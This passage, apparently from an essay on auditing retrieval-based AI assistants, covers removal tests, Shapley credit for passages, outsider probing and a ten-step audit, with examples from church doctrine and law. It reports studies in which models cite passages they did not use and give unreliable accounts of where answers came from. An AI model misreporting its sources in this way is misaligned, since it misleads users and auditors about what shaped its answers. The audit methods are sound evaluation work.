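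An auditor who doesn't repeat questions can mistake ordinary variation for an effect of changing the sources. Ning and Li expanded a web search index from one section to seven and asked each of 400 questions twice before the change and twice after. Answers from before and after differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, but two answers from the same index differed 10.9% of the time, so the expansion accounted for only about 10 points. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points, because many gains and losses cancelled out and other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. The answer changed consistently on 40 of the 400 questions, which a builder who tracked only accuracy would have missed.

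Deleting text can also change a model's answers just by shortening the input, so the auditor should separately delete the same amount of unrelated text and compare the results. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) reports that deleting the correct answer from the text supplied to a model lowered its score by 37 to 65 points, while deleting an equal length of other text lowered it by at most 13. In the church's library, the auditor could remove the same number of passages about hymns and flowers.

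*MuninAI* includes a removal test on 50 scientific questions that each depended on a single paper. With the papers in the library, one model answered 64% correctly. Without them, it answered 4% correctly and declined 86%. Of the 32 questions it had got right, it now declined 28, got three wrong and still got one right. The developers blocked web access so that the model couldn't find the missing papers online. They also found that an earlier version of the test was invalid, because a second index still held passages from the papers they thought they had removed. An auditor should therefore search for the removed texts before asking any questions, to check that they are gone.

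Most positions in a contested tradition don't depend on one document, so a removal test will seldom give such a clear result. If Δ is close to zero, the retriever may never have found the removed texts, other texts may say the same thing, or the model may have learned the position in training. Checking the retriever's logs can confirm the first explanation. Removing every text that states the position, not just the most famous one, tests the second.

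### Sharing credit among passages

An auditor may also want to know which of the retrieved passages produced a particular answer. Leave-one-out attribution removes each passage in turn. If U is a score for the answer, such as the number of positions it states, then passage i gets

U(all passages) − U(all except i).

This is simple but handles duplicate sources badly. Suppose a model receives the synod's decree, a leaflet that repeats it, and the minority report. The answer earns one point for stating the rule and one for mentioning the congregations that decline.

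| Passage | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| Decree | 0 | 0.5 |
| Leaflet | 0 | 0.5 |
| Minority report | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 |

The decree and the leaflet both state the rule, so removing only one of them does not change the answer. Leave-one-out attribution therefore suggests that neither passage mattered.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. It adds the passages one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one raises the score, and averages the results. The decree comes before the leaflet in half the orders and gets the point for the rule each time, so its credit is 0.5. Only this method meets all four conditions listed in *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025): the credits add up to the full score, interchangeable passages get equal credit, a passage that never changes the score gets none, and credits from separate scores can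 be added together.

The drawback is that m passages have 2^m possible combinations, and each combination needs its own answer. The table shows how many answers are needed for ten passages on the 40 funeral questions with five runs each.

| Method | Versions of each question | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one group | 2 | 400 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 2,200 |
| Approximate Shapley | 100 | 20,000 |
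| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 204,800 |

The approximate figure assumes ten sampled combinations per passage, a rule of thumb from *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). *ContextCite* (2024) describes another shortcut, which takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer. This shortcut can fail when many sources contain the same information, which is normal in a library full of restatements.

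Patel and colleagues cut the computation to less than 6% of what an exact calculation needs by scoring sources instead of removing them. Their method splits an answer into key points, has a model score how well each source supports each point, and computes the Shapley values from those scores. They designed it for paying publishers, and it seems well suited to that. Its weakness for an audit is that it measures support, not influence, so a passage can get credit for a sentence that the model would have written without it.

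All of these methods divide credit among the passages that reached the model. They can't detect a text that ranked just too low to be included, and they don't show how the answer would change if a passage were removed from the library, because another would take its place. For most questions about curation, removing a whole group of texts takes less work and answers them more directly.

### What outsiders can test

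A user, journalist or scholar usually can't remove anything from a company's library, but can still learn a good deal by asking questions.

An auditor can ask pairs of questions that differ in only one respect. For example, the minority report might come up when an outsider asks why some congregations refuse cremation, but never in twenty tries at asking whether the church allows it. The report is then in the library but doesn't appear in answers to the ordinary question. The auditor can also vary the user's background by adding "I am Sephardic" or "I live in Ohio" to otherwise identical questions. Such pairs can prove that an answer depends on wording or on who is asking, but not whether the retriever or the model is responsible.

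Counting cited sources requires more questions but no special access. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 AI search models, collected in spring 2025. On a scale where 1 means that two models cite news outlets in the same proportions, pairs of models from the same company scored 0.82 to 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored 0.11 to 0.58. The news outlets a reader saw therefore depended largely on which company's model they used. Yang found no significant link between users' preferences and the quality or political leaning of the news sources cited, so a builder can't rely on complaints to reveal a slanted selection.

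A count of the sources an assistant cites is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a Catholic assistant cites 60 articles on women deacons and 54 oppose the idea, the cause could be the library it searches, the way it ranks sources or the balance of the published literature. Comparing its citations with an outside list of authorities helps to tell these causes apart.

A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small model answer questions from five passages, then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to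 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set drawn from the wider web. Larger models may do better, but counting an assistant's citations doesn't measure which sources shaped its answer.

Outsiders can also ask the assistant, "Which text or scholar makes the best case against this answer, and where?" A Catholic assistant should be able to name Zagano or another scholar who argues for women deacons. A legal assistant working from the law as it stood in 2002 should be able to cite Stevens's dissent in *Bowers*. If the assistant links to the text, the text is available to it. If it names the text without a link, the name may have come from general training. If it names nobody, this doesn't prove that the text is missing, because the search may have failed.

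Finally, an outsider can repeat the same questions every month and keep the answers. Ning and Li's results show why the auditor should ask each question several times on each date. A change larger than the usual variation shows that the company altered something, which could be the library, the model or the instructions. Questions whose answers nobody disputes help identify the cause, because a new model will probably change the style of those answers too. Events with known dates are especially useful. A court blocked the federal vaccine schedule on 16 March 2026, so anyone who had been asking about the rotavirus vaccine each week could have measured how long an assistant took to reflect the ruling.

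### Telling the library from the model

Suppose an assistant calls a disputed question settled. Its library may be one-sided, or the model may have learned that view in general training and would repeat it with any library. A builder can tell these causes apart by changing either the library or the model while keeping the other fixed. These invented figures extend the funeral test to a second model and to runs with no library.

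| Share of answers that mention the refusals | No library | Library without the report | Full library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Model B | 2% | 4% | 50% |

Including the report raises the rate at which model A mentions the refusals by 27 points and model B's rate by 46, so the library affects both models' answers. Without the report, the two libraries are identical but model A still mentions the refusals more often, so that difference comes from the models. The rest of the library adds only two or three points.

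The figures for answers given without retrieval are only a rough guide, because a model may draw on different knowledge when it has no source texts. Ning and Li treat such answers as a reference point, not a direct measure of a model's knowledge. In their study, 29 of the 40 questions whose answers changed consistently also had a stable answer without retrieval. That answer matched only the smaller index's answer in 11 cases, only the larger index's in 10, and neither in eight. The larger index therefore did not simply move answers away from those the model gave without retrieval, or back towards them.

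The two influences also overlap. Retrievers tend to select passages whose answers the underlying model already rates as likely, so a leaning from general training can affect which passages are retrieved. Running the test with both keyword search and dense search would give some idea of the size of this effect.

For plain facts, the builder can use a neater method, which is to make a private copy of the library and change a harmless detail everywhere it appears, such as the year of the synod's vote from 1990 to 1987. The assistant is relying on the library if it answers 1987 and on its general training if it answers 1990. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) used the same method, giving models a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo.

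They mainly studied what a model does when asked whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. After a model had answered, they deleted or replaced the document in its working memory and then asked. In their main experiments, its reply never changed, so it wasn't rereading the document to check. They then copied in the internal state that the same question and answer had produced in a run with a different document, and the reply followed the copied state in every eligible case. Models' replies about their sources therefore draw on a trace of how they produced the answer. But the researchers do not claim that the replies are generally accurate, and they kept only runs in which the model had first replied as expected. When Naphade's model had several documents to choose from, it identified the most influential one only about a quarter of the time. An auditor can therefore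 use such a reply as a lead, but not as a finding.

Outsiders have fewer options, but if they know which company's model an assistant runs on, they can put the same questions to that model directly. If both sets of answers present the matter as settled, the model is the more likely cause. If only the assistant's answers do, the cause is more likely to be its library or instructions. This is weak evidence, because the assistant may use a different version of the model and the assistant's instructions are usually secret.

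### An audit in order

A builder with full access could carry out the whole audit as follows.

1. Write the questions, the positions to look for and the size of change that would matter before running anything. People from each side of the main disputes should contribute questions, and about a third should be on undisputed points, to catch an assistant that invents disagreement.
2. Save the exact library, model version, instructions and search settings, and turn off web access.
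3. Ask every question five times with the normal system. The variation between these answers is the baseline for everything that follows.
4. Ask the same questions of the same model without the library.
5. Answer each disputed question from one source, school or guideline at a time, and label the pairs of answers as Li and colleagues did. This shows where the choice of source could change what a user is told.
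6. For each of those disputes, remove all the texts that state one position, search every index to confirm that they are gone, and ask again. Then restore them and remove an equal amount of unrelated text.
7. Hide which version produced each answer before grading. Use a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the answers, and have two people who know the tradition grade a random sample, including answers that the judge did not flag. Report how often they agree on the whole sample, not just on the easy part.
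8. Read the original passages behind each important difference. The cause may be a missing text, a failed search, an omission by the model or a genuine disagreement in the tradition, and each needs a different remedy. A new text won't help if the retriever already ignores the old one.
9. Publish the questions, the results with their error ranges, and the names of the people who decided what counted as a position.
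10. Repeat steps 3 and 7 whenever the library, the model or the instructions change.

For one dispute and 40 questions, steps 3, 4 and 6 produce 800 answers, few enough for two people to read in full. An outsider can do steps 1, 3, 7 and 9 and replace the rest with paired questions, citation counts and requests for opposing authorities. The outsider's audit would show what the assistant tells people about a dispute, and the builder would have to explain why it gives those answers.
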